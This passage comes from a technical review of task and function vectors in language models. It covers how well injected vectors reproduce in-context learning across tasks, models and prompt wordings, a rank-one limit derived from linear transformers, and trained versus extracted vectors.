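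| Reverse the sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

All 12 averages were above the expected range. Choosing the best layer and strength inflates the scores a little, but not enough to explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.47. The expectations came from a theory about kinds of computation, which predicted that tasks that manipulate letters would fail. But the uppercase task worked well in Llama and Gemma and failed only in Mistral. Nadaf suggests that models of this size may have learned these letter changes as patterns instead of processing the letters one by one.

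The first-letter scores are less reliable than the others. Nadaf counts an answer as correct if the expected text appears anywhere in the output. In this task the expected text is one letter, so a model that repeated "banana" would pass because the word contains a "b". In the synonym task, good answers can be marked wrong because most words have several good synonyms and the answer key lists only one.

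For capitals and hypernyms, the choice of model matters more than the task. The hypernym vector scores 0.09 in base Llama and 0.90 in base Gemma, so the kind of task alone can't determine whether steering works.

### Does a model's own accuracy predict the result?

The best predictor of steered accuracy that Nadaf found is the model's accuracy on the same kind of prompt without a vector. Across the 12 tasks, the two correlate at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that vectors redirect abilities the model already has and don't teach it new ones.

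The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. A steered score includes the queries the model would have answered correctly anyway, so even a vector with no effect would produce a perfect correlation. A better test is whether unsteered accuracy predicts the gain in accuracy. In Nadaf's published scores it mostly doesn't, with correlations from about −0.25 to 0.36 across the six models. Easy tasks have less room to improve, which lowers these figures somewhat.

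Accuracy without examples is also a poor measure of ability, as some of Nadaf's results show:

| Model | Task | No examples | With vector | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | Antonym | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Llama, base | Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, chat | Hypernym | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Hypernym | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama, base | To uppercase | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

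Mistral hardly ever gives an antonym when the prompt only asks for one, but it clearly can. In the published scores, accuracy with five examples correlates with steered accuracy at about 0.82 to 0.94, and the correlation is stronger than for accuracy without examples in all six models. Accuracy with five examples also accounts for the hypernym gap, because the base versions of Llama and Gemma score 0.09 and 0.92 respectively on that task. This makes sense because Nadaf extracts each vector from prompts with five examples, so there is little for the vector to capture if the examples don't get the model to do the task.

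Even this correlation may partly reflect how Nadaf measured accuracy. Mistral's base version named the right capital only 18% of the time with five examples, while the older LLaMA 7B reached 80% in Hendel and colleagues' experiments. Mistral can surely name more capitals than that, so something about the prompts or the scoring probably lowered its score. The same problem would also lower its steered score, making the two scores correlate for a reason unrelated to ability.

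A simpler argument supports Nadaf's conclusion. A vector made from prompts about other countries doesn't contain the capital of Peru, so if the model answers "Lima" after the injection, the link between Peru and Lima must have come from its weights. One could test this directly by making a capitals vector, training the model further on the capitals of some invented countries, and checking whether the model names those capitals when the old vector is injected.

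However, a model that can do a task when given examples may still do it poorly with a vector. Llama's base version converts words to uppercase 86% of the time with five examples but only 41% with the vector. Todd and colleagues found a larger gap in GPT-J on the task of picking the last verb in a list and putting it in the past tense. The model did this 89% of the time with ten examples and 18% with a function vector.

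### Finding "not" and working out what it negates

Yanaka and Yamamoto compared two tasks that use the same sentences. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation cue is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". One task was to pick out the cue. The other was to identify the scope, with the cue already marked, and the models had to give their answer in one of four formats. These are the accuracies in percent with ten examples and no vector:

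| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Write out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark each token 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

With a vector and no examples, accuracy was 80% to 90% for finding the cue and 0% to 50% for finding the scope, where the vector had almost no effect on GPT-J. Both ranges cover only sentences that the model got right with ten examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto dropped the format with zeros and ones because neither model could do the task that way.

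The data contain only three cue words, so the success with cues may just come from making "not" more likely. Neither model beat the simple baseline on this task even with examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the failure with scope. Extracting several tokens may be a hard task to recognise from examples, or the models may not grasp scope itself. Answer length can't be the whole problem, because vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word. However, the models were bad at that format to begin with. In the most telling case, a single vector doesn't bring out an ability the model has. Qwen3-4B writes out the scope correctly 76% of the time when given examples, well above the baseline, but a vector recovers at most half of the answers on those same sentences.

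### Precise tasks and changes of behaviour

Function vectors did better on word tasks, and in-context vectors did better on changes of behaviour. To explain this, Brumley and colleagues added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most influential attention heads for each task. Function vectors worked well on tasks where the total was high, such as capitals, and badly where it was low, such as removing toxicity. If no small group of heads carries a behaviour, a vector made from a few heads will miss most of it.

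The settings may explain some of the difference too. Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of examples for the in-context vectors and reported the best results, but left the function vectors at their original strength. They also injected the function vectors about a third of the way through the model's layers. When they moved the injection to a middle layer, average performance on the behaviour tasks rose by about 10%, and using two middle layers raised it by up to 21%. The same changes lowered performance on the word tasks. Even with the same kind of vector, behaviour tasks might therefore need injection at later layers, and at more of them, than word tasks do.

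Two in-context vectors made from the same number of examples of the same behaviour could have very different effects, depending on which examples were used. At high strengths, the vectors made the model's text repetitive, and the strength at which this happened varied from task to task.

Later work leaves the broad pattern in place but makes its cause less clear. Nadaf's vectors, which use the whole hidden state and no selection of heads, still reversed the sentiment of a phrase at most 20% of the time. But Yang and colleagues chose attention heads by a different criterion, and the vector they made from them controlled the sentiment of short film reviews. So a vector's source isn't enough to predict whether it will work for a given behaviour.

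### Thirty-six models

Most of these experiments cover only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

The table shows the share of all model-task combinations in which the steered model reached at least a given fraction of the accuracy it had when given five examples instead.

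| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Every row uses the best layer for each combination. The middle row also uses the best of eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024. Da Silva and colleagues chose these settings using the same 50 queries on which they report accuracy, which inflates the vectors' results. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes. In about a quarter of the combinations, no setting reached half the accuracy that examples give.

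The top row is a little unfair to the original method because Da Silva and colleagues used fewer heads than Todd and colleagues had. Their default was at most 16 heads for models with up to 14 billion weights and at most 64 for larger ones, while Todd and colleagues had used 50 for Llama 2 13B and 100 for Llama 2 70B.

The totals also depend heavily on translation, which makes up eight of the 11 tasks. Function vectors did poorly in many models on the four tasks that translate out of English. Results on those four tasks improved with 64 or 128 heads, whereas the other tasks tended to do best with fewer.

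Nadaf's results look quite different, with at least 80% accuracy on English to Spanish in every model. But Nadaf's prompts ask for Spanish by name, so the vector doesn't have to convey which language to use. Da Silva and colleagues took their word pairs and methods from the original experiments, where the prompts don't indicate the language.

Some models don't fit the idea that a few heads carry the task. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, a function vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. At that point the vector sums over half of all heads, which is closer to an average of the whole attention output than to a selection of heads.

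Da Silva and colleagues looked for a property that distinguishes responsive models from unresponsive ones. They compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, hidden state size, attention type and context length, and found no pattern. They suspect that training data matter but couldn't test this because the models differ in too many other ways.

Task vectors may work better in larger models. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion weights or more, but seven models are too few to be sure, and the replacement method still depended strongly on choosing the right layer.

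Function vectors worked better on average in models trained to follow instructions, especially where the base model had responded badly, but task vectors worked worse. With Nadaf's mean-difference vectors, which are also added to the state, this training raised accuracy by an average of 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. In Llama, average accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.68 with the vector, but only from 0.22 to 0.27 without it. The vector is therefore more effective in the chat version, beyond that version's small advantage at the tasks without it.

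All these methods need access to a model's hidden states, so the experiments cover only models with public weights. The largest had about 70 billion weights, and the newer Qwen3-4B, used in the negation experiments, is small. These experiments don't show how the strongest current models would respond.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can rise while the vector makes many individual answers worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how often this happens with vectors for behaviours, such as agreeing with the user or preferring immediate rewards. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For each question, they calculated

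$$m = \text{score}(y_+) - \text{score}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_-$ is the other one, and each score is the model's output before softmax. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line measures how well the vector steers that question, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model the wrong way.

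If the slope is 2 for 60 questions and −1 for the other 40, the average is 0.8. That looks like a success, but the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found real cases like this in several datasets, where almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Part of the variation came from features that should have been irrelevant. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B also tended to be easy to steer in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, so the success of steering seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

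Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven kinds of prompt for making such vectors. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs, and none was clearly best. A vector was more likely to work when the individual differences averaged to make it pointed in similar directions. If two pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which represents neither pair well because each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the average.

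*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found the same relationship across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B. It also found that steering was more reliable when hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector's direction. A researcher can check both properties before injecting the vector, but they may not predict success on word tasks, because all of this evidence comes from steering behaviours.

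For word tasks, the accuracy scores themselves limit how much harm could be hidden. If a model answers a share $p_0$ of queries correctly without the vector and $p_1$ with it, the share that the vector has spoiled is at most

$$\min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

GPT-J answers only 5.5% of bare queries correctly, so a function vector can turn at most 5.5% of them from right to wrong. In Nadaf's test of English-to-Spanish translation with the base version of Llama, steering raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.83. Only 17% of the steered answers were wrong, so the vector can have made at most 17% of the queries go from right to wrong. For plurals in the chat version of Gemma, steered accuracy was 1.00, so the vector made no correct answers wrong.

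This limit covers only answers that change from right to wrong. A vector could also make the right answer less likely on queries the model already got wrong, and this would not change accuracy. Reporting the change in the right answer's probability for each query would reveal these cases.

Nadaf reports that average accuracy fell below the unsteered level in no more than 1% of cases. This is limited evidence that steering is harmless, because Nadaf picks the best result over many layers and strengths. Those settings will nearly always include one where the vector does almost nothing, so the score would be close to the unsteered one.

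### Answers longer than one token

Most of the accuracies are for very short answers. When an answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues score only the first one, so a model that starts a word correctly and then goes wrong still passes. Nadaf lets the model write up to five tokens for most tasks and ten for reversing sentiment. The two tasks with the lowest averages, reversing sentiment and spelling a word backwards, also usually need answers of several tokens. They are hard in other ways too, and the models did badly on them even with examples. The exception was the chat version of Llama, which spelled 47% of words backwards with five examples and 19% with the vector.

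Todd and colleagues also let GPT-J continue ordinary sentences for five or more tokens, adding the vector again at each new token. In one example, the model with the French vector completed a definition of "daily" with "tous les jours", so the effect can last for a whole phrase. It can also last too long, as when the model translated "link" and then kept writing in French, although the task was to translate one word. With the capitals vector, the model mentioned Minsk twice in quick succession in a sentence about a trip to Belarus. These are selected examples, and the accuracy scores for this test only measure whether the right word appears somewhere in the continuation.

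Tikhonov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on longer answers. They built their 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, with 30 pairs of inputs and outputs per task. A single vector worked well on few of the tasks, which may be because complex outputs seemed to draw on several vectors for different parts of the task.

A single score for a long answer doesn't show where it goes wrong. In the negation experiments, for instance, the scope is a run of words from the sentence, so a model that starts in the right place may only have to copy the words that follow and then stop. Scoring the start, the copied words and the stopping point separately would show which of them the vector fails to convey.

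## Why can one fixed vector not reproduce some tasks?

A task vector can fail on a task even when every answer is one token long and the model does the task perfectly from examples. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for instance, the rule is to swap the case of each letter. Llama-7B gets this right every time with ten examples, but its accuracy is only 55% when a task vector replaces them. Yet separate vectors for the two halves of the task reach 91% for lowercase to uppercase and 99% for the reverse.

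Dong and colleagues ran this experiment to test a theory about what a task vector is. They conjecture that the injected vector acts as a single example, a weighted blend of the examples in the original prompt. They first called this the linear combination conjecture. Their ICLR 2026 version describes the vector as one representative example distilled from the originals. If they are right, an injected vector cannot reproduce some tasks, because no single example can convey them.

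### Blending the examples loses the pairs

The theory comes from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so that each layer only multiplies and adds. Its examples are pairs of vectors, $x_i$ and $y_i = Wx_i$, and its job is to work out the matrix $W$ and apply it to a new input. If each token holds a complete pair, the best single attention layer predicts $W'x$ for the query $x$, with

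$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top = YX^\top$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs of the examples. This is one step of gradient descent from a starting guess of zero. It works because each term equals $Wx_i x_i^\top$, and over many random inputs the products $x_i x_i^\top$ average out to a multiple of the identity matrix.

In a prompt with arrows, the input, the arrow and the output are separate tokens. Dong and colleagues show that a well-trained first layer can then do two things. It joins each input to its output, and it fills each arrow's position with a weighted sum of all the examples. If $\beta$ is the list of weights, the arrow holds the pair $(X\beta, Y\beta)$, apart from scaling. A researcher who moves that state into a prompt with only a query gives the model exactly one pair to learn from, so its estimate becomes

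$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the vector $Y\beta$. The query can change only the output's length and sign.

A small invented case shows what is lost when examples are blended. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), and let the task be to swap them. With two separate examples, "a → A" and "A → a", the sum of the two products is the matrix that swaps the two numbers. If the examples are blended with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, the input becomes (0.8, 0.2) and the output becomes (0.2, 0.8).

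| Query | Right answer | Separate examples | Blended example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.16, 0.64) |
| A = (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.04, 0.16) |

Both outputs in the last column point in the same direction, towards "A", so the model would get the first query right and the second wrong. Other positive weights can reverse which query it gets right, but they can't make it get both right. Weights of opposite sign, such as 1 and −1, would put the larger number in the right place for both queries, but the outputs, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), still wouldn't equal the right answers.

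Dong and colleagues trained linear transformers of this kind, and the learned weights closely matched the predicted structure. Injecting an arrow's state into a prompt with no examples worked about as well as giving the model one real example. But they only tested tasks whose matrix $W$ had rank one, so the test could not have shown the predicted failure.

They also found that these models were equally accurate with and without arrow tokens in the prompt. According to their analysis, the blended examples become useful as backup copies when training randomly drops tokens.

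### Tasks that run in both directions

The limit matters most for tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, so that $x$ has to become $y$ and $y$ has to become $x$. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W = uv^\top$ does both. Then

$$y = Wx = (v \cdot x)\,u, \qquad x = Wy = (v \cdot y)\,u$$

Both vectors are multiples of $u$, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y = cx$, and substituting for $x$ gives $y = c^2y$. Therefore $c^2 = 1$, so either $x = y$ or $x = -y$. Both cases are possible, since $W = xx^\top/\lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to itself and its negative maps $x$ to $-x$.

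A rank-one map can therefore copy a word or reverse its sign but can't perform any other swap. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. They ran most tasks in each direction separately and then mixed the two directions.

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Examples, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
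| Present tense and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The vector does badly on every mixed task except antonyms and copying. Dong and colleagues identify these two tasks with the two permitted cases, $x = -y$ and $x = y$ respectively. On the letter task, the model with the vector outputs the right letter, but not reliably in the right case.

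Accuracy with examples also falls on mixed tasks, to between 0.52 and 0.80 except on the letter task, antonyms and copying. The difficulty of the tasks therefore explains part of the vector's low score, but not all of it. The vector keeps between 69% and 101% of the accuracy that examples give on tasks with a single direction, but only between 51% and 67% on the eight tasks that mix two different mappings. The letter task is the cleanest comparison because accuracy with examples doesn't fall there.

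### Does the proof apply to Llama?

The proof covers the linear model, and its extension to Llama rests on an analogy. Dong and colleagues support the analogy by mapping which tokens influence which others in a language model. At one layer, each answer token is influenced mainly by its own pair. Two layers later, just before the best layer for injection, the last arrow is influenced by all the answers. This resembles the joining and blending in the linear model, but it doesn't show that the later layers turn the blend into a rank-one map.

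Taken literally, the theory predicts far more failures than occur. If every answer were a multiple of one vector, Llama couldn't answer "A" to "a" and "C" to "c", so the vector would also fail on the one-way letter task, where it scores 0.91.

Copying is a problem for the same reason. The proof allows a matrix that copies one particular $x$, but a single rank-one matrix can copy all 26 letters only if their vectors lie on one line, in which case they would differ only in length and sign. The theory therefore does not predict the score of 0.98.

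Llama must be getting part of each answer from somewhere other than the blended example. Its weights already link "a" with "A", and the query's own state remains available to later layers. Once the query's state survives, even a rank-one change can swap the case of a letter. Suppose each letter's state is $s + pu$, where $s$ identifies the letter, $u$ is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to $s$, and $p$ is 1 for uppercase and −1 for lowercase. Adding the output of the rank-one matrix $-2uu^\top$ gives

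$$(s + pu) - 2pu = s - pu$$

which is the same letter in the other case. So the failure on mixed letters doesn't follow from rank alone.

Antonyms raise a similar difficulty. Todd and colleagues use them as evidence against a fixed offset, whereas Dong and colleagues treat them as simple negation. These positions are compatible, because going from $x$ to $-x$ means adding $-2x$, which differs for every word. But the experiment doesn't check whether antonyms have opposite vectors in Llama. Words like "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts and usually have similar embeddings. They may be opposites along one direction, such as size, but so could uppercase and lowercase letters.

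Another possible explanation is the dummy query at the end of the source prompt. In a mixed task, that query calls for only one of the two operations. If it is "k", the state at the arrow may already contain "answer in uppercase" when the researcher copies it. The vector would then work for lowercase test queries, fail for uppercase ones, and score about 50% overall. Antonyms and copying would not have this problem, because their queries don't fall into two groups that need different treatment.

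This explanation fits the letter results at least as well as the rank argument does, and a researcher could easily check it by separating the test queries that come from the same side as the dummy query from those that don't. High accuracy on one group and almost none on the other would suggest that the dummy query is the cause. But if the vector always produced the same direction of the task, whatever the dummy query, that would favour the rank argument.

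### Adding more vectors

If one vector acts as one example, several vectors should act as several. Dong and colleagues tried this by injecting at every arrow in a prompt, with each vector taken from a different set of ten examples. These are the average accuracies on mixed tasks in Llama-13B, in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
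| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The first row fits the conjecture fairly well, since a vector made from ten examples is worth more than one real example and less than two. The last column fits it less well, since the extra vectors add only 1.3 to 2.1 points, about as much as results vary between repeated trials, and less than one point in Pythia-12B. If rank were the main obstacle, five vectors should help much more than one.

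Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the order in which a language model processes text. Only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt, so the model relies on it most. Hendel and colleagues' conflict test supports this, because changing the last arrow's state was enough to make the model stop performing the task in its examples. The method also keeps the examples in the prompt, so it can improve on their results but can't replace them.

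Tikhonov and colleagues inject several vectors, each at a different point in the output. They use the car-record task, on which a single vector failed. The language model has to extract a car's colour, city and model from a description, and each prompt has seven examples. As the model writes the record for a new car, they replace its state at layer 15 with the state from the matching position in the last example. For instance, just before the model writes the colour, it receives the state from just before "green" in the example.

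The model writes the colour of the new car, whereas it would write "green" if that state simply contained the next word. The state seems to convey something like "now give the colour", and the model takes the colour from the description. In one detailed example, only the state from the colour position had this effect, and the states before the city and the model name did not.

The table gives the average probability of the right token over 100 cars.

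| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for the field names are weak evidence because those names are the same in every record, so the injected state could be carrying the next word, as a late replacement does. The colours, cities and models differ between cars, so their gains are harder to explain by copying.

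Tikhonov and colleagues consider whether the arrow's state contains the whole task but is too noisy, or lacks part of the task. They favour the second explanation, which is consistent with how the model normally works. When the prompt contains examples, the model can attend to them again before it writes each token, so it doesn't have to store the city and the model name at the arrow, several tokens before it uses them.

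The record task fails because the information arrives at other times. This limit differs from the one in the rank argument, because the task does not require two opposite mappings. Even on tasks with short answers, Tikhonov and colleagues found signs that the vector carries only part of the task. Across their 3,096 tasks, another language model marked each response for format and correctness, and the format marks were consistently higher. Some of that difference comes from the marking rules, which give even a wrong label full marks for format in a classification task.

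### A vector that depends on the query

Another way round the limit is to compute a new vector for each query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* does this at the model's last layer. If $h$ is the query's final hidden state without examples, the steered state is

$$h' = h + Wh$$

To find the matrix $W$, the method runs 256 queries both with and without 30 examples in the prompt. It then picks the $W$ that best predicts the difference between the two final states:

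$$\min_W \sum_{j=1}^{256} \left\lVert h^{\text{with}}_j - h_j - W h_j \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the entries of $W$ small. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so it doesn't need gradient descent. The 256 queries don't need labels. The resulting matrix can have a rank of up to 256.

The paper compares this with simpler and more complex versions on eight text-classification datasets. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has to choose among the permitted labels.

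| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples and no vector | 63.5% |
| Fixed vector at the last layer | 55.7% |
| Hendel's task vector at the best layer | 70.8% |
| Linear function of the query's state | 75.2% |
| Small neural network applied to the query's state | 77.7% |
| 30 examples | 82.7% |

The fixed vector in the second row is the average difference between the two final states. It scores 19.5 points lower than the linear function and reduces accuracy below that of the bare query. The paper concludes that the vector has to depend on the query.

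That conclusion holds for the last layer but not for middle layers, because the layers after them can still process each query differently. Hendel's method reaches 70.8% with the same vector for every query, so the linear function's advantage is about 5 points instead of 19.5. The advantage shrinks to about 3 points when both methods use the same 256 queries.

A method that uses more fixed vectors can also do as well as the linear function on some models. I2CL adds fixed vectors at every layer and tunes their strengths on labelled data. With that tuning, it beat the linear function on both Llama 2 models, by 6 points on the smaller and 1 point on the larger. It scored 4 to 9 points lower than the linear function on the other three models.

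The linear function does less well on tasks that require longer answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 22% with no examples and 50% with examples. The best version of the method reached 29%, and only when it adjusted the state at every token. On English-to-French translation, the method closed less than a third of the gap between the scores with no examples and with 30 examples. The matrix for Llama-3.1-8B contains nearly 17 million numbers, against 4,096 in a fixed vector, so the method loses much of the compactness that made task vectors interesting.

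### Training the vector instead of extracting it

All the fixed vectors described so far come from states the model produced while reading examples. A researcher can also start from an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent, as Subramani and colleagues did to make GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors for seven tasks: capitals, capitalisation, antonyms and four kinds of text classification. With the model frozen, they adjusted the vector $\theta$ to minimise

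$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a query without examples and $y$ is its correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors did better on average than both task vectors and function vectors at every layer. In early layers, they matched or beat a prompt with eight examples. On film reviews, a single vector of 4,096 numbers reached 92.9% accuracy, slightly above a standard fine-tuning method that trained twice as many numbers.

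The trained vectors kept some of their effect even in late layers, where extracted ones do almost nothing. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that no layer is too late for the model to use an injected vector. The average may overstate how well late vectors work, though, because four of the seven tasks have at most six possible labels. A late vector can help with those tasks by raising the scores of the permitted labels, which requires no further computation. It can't help with antonyms that way, so the late-layer results on antonyms would be a better test of whether the model can still use the vector.

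Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, tested how many tasks a single trained vector can make a model perform. They placed a meaningless placeholder token in the prompt and replaced its state at layer 2 with the vector. The rest of the prompt gave a task number and a word, such as "Task 3: France". They trained one vector on a group of tasks drawn at random from a collection that included capitals, currencies, antonyms and translation. In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, accuracy showed no clear drop as the group grew to nine tasks, the most they tried.

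This result depends on the task number, which specifies which of the nine tasks to perform, so the vector can work like a numbered list of instructions. In the mixed letter task, the model has to infer the direction from the query itself. Ardoin and colleagues don't state whether they tested the vectors on new words, so memorised answers could account for some of the accuracy.

The vector's position probably also helps. It has its own token position near the start of the prompt, and attention heads in about 30 later layers can read from it. It is therefore more like an extra word in the prompt than like a state at the last arrow, which the model must also use to produce the answer.

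In the same paper, Ardoin and colleagues train a small network to build a vector from a written instruction. The network gives each token of the instruction a weight, and the vector is the weighted sum of the tokens' states at layer 12. On the eight tasks used in training, these vectors gave 85.4% accuracy on test prompts, compared with 86.9% for the full instruction. On three new tasks, they gave 63.0%, compared with 95.0% for the full instruction. A single vector could therefore work almost as well as the instruction on the training tasks, but the network was much less reliable at building one for a task it hadn't seen.

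### Why training can get past the limit

Training the vector wouldn't remove the rank limit in the linear model. Any vector injected into that model, trained or not, acts as one pair $(a, b)$, which the model turns into the rank-one matrix $ba^\top$. If trained vectors can do more in real language models, the reason must be something the linear model leaves out.

The most likely candidate is that a real model can use a vector to select a computation already stored in its weights. Suppose the weights contain a matrix $S$ that swaps lowercase and uppercase, and a non-linear component $g$ that equals 1 when the vector $v$ is present and 0 otherwise. The model could then compute

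$$\text{output} = (1 - g(v))\,x + g(v)\,Sx$$

Without the vector, the model repeats the letter, but adding the vector makes it change uppercase to lowercase and lowercase to uppercase. The matrix $S$ can have any rank because the vector only has to turn $S$ on.

Whether such a vector exists depends on the model's weights, but extraction may miss it even if it exists. Extraction yields only the states that the model reaches at an arrow, which may be tied to the dummy query or lack information that the model would normally get by looking at the examples again. Gradient descent can search the whole space of vectors, including states that no prompt would produce. A trained vector's success therefore shows that the model can perform the task with a vector, but not how it performs the task when it learns from examples.

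The mixed letter task would be a good way to compare a trained vector with an extracted one. A researcher could train one vector on half the alphabet, with no task number in the prompt, and test it on both cases of the remaining letters. If it came close to the 100% that Llama-7B reaches with examples, the extracted vector's 55% would reflect how that vector was made. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might not have found a vector that works.

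## Does the vector still work when the task is worded differently?

Todd and colleagues make each function vector from prompts in a single question-and-answer layout. If the vector represents the task and not just that layout, it should also work in prompts that look different. They tested this on GPT-J with 20 other templates. These don't name the task and change only the labels and separators, for instance to "Input:" and "Output:", to an arrow, or to "x:" and "f(x):".

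| Prompts | No vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original template | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Zero-shot, 20 other templates | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| Shuffled labels, original template | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Shuffled labels, 20 other templates | 32.3% | 76.2% |

The scores are averages over the six main tasks. On zero-shot prompts, the gain from the vector falls from 52 points to 34, although Todd and colleagues call the two sets of results similar. With shuffled labels, the gain falls only from 52 to 44, perhaps because the ten wrong examples still show the model where an answer goes.

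The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, where an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the next five tokens.

| Sentence, with the query word in place of x | No vector | Antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

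The most striking result is in the last row, where the sentence calls for a synonym but the vector still produces an antonym about half the time. The scoring is lenient, since "not cold" would count as a correct answer for "hot", but under the same scoring the antonym almost never appears without the vector. The other five tasks gave comparable results. With the capitals vector, for example, GPT-J continued a sentence about the Netherlands with Amsterdam instead of tulips, windmills and cheese.

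### Prompts that already name the task

Nadaf varied the wording more systematically, with eight templates for each of the 12 tasks. A vector made from one template went into prompts written with each of the other seven, which gives 56 combinations per task and 4,032 across the six models. These are some of the accuracies for the base version of Llama:

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
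| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Antonym | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Country to capital | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| To uppercase | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Most losses are below 0.10, and the largest, for Spanish, is 0.18. A vector's accuracy on its own wording correlates strongly with its accuracy on the others (0.80 to 0.93). Nadaf concludes that most failures come from poor vectors rather than incompatible wordings, and attributes the Spanish loss to a few templates that gave weak vectors.

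That explanation is incomplete, because a vector that is equally weak on every wording would lower both columns by the same amount and create no gap between them. Some of the Spanish vectors must work better on their own wording than on others. This could happen if the model already translates well with a certain wording. The examples would then change its hidden state very little, so the mean-difference vector would be weak. It would still score well on its own wording, mostly because of the wording itself, but badly on others.

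Nadaf also sorted the templates into four styles: natural sentences, symbolic expressions such as "antonym(big) =", questions and formal statements. Vectors transferred as well between templates of different styles as between templates of the same style. In base Llama, average accuracy was 0.44 between styles and 0.42 within them. Nadaf infers from this that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

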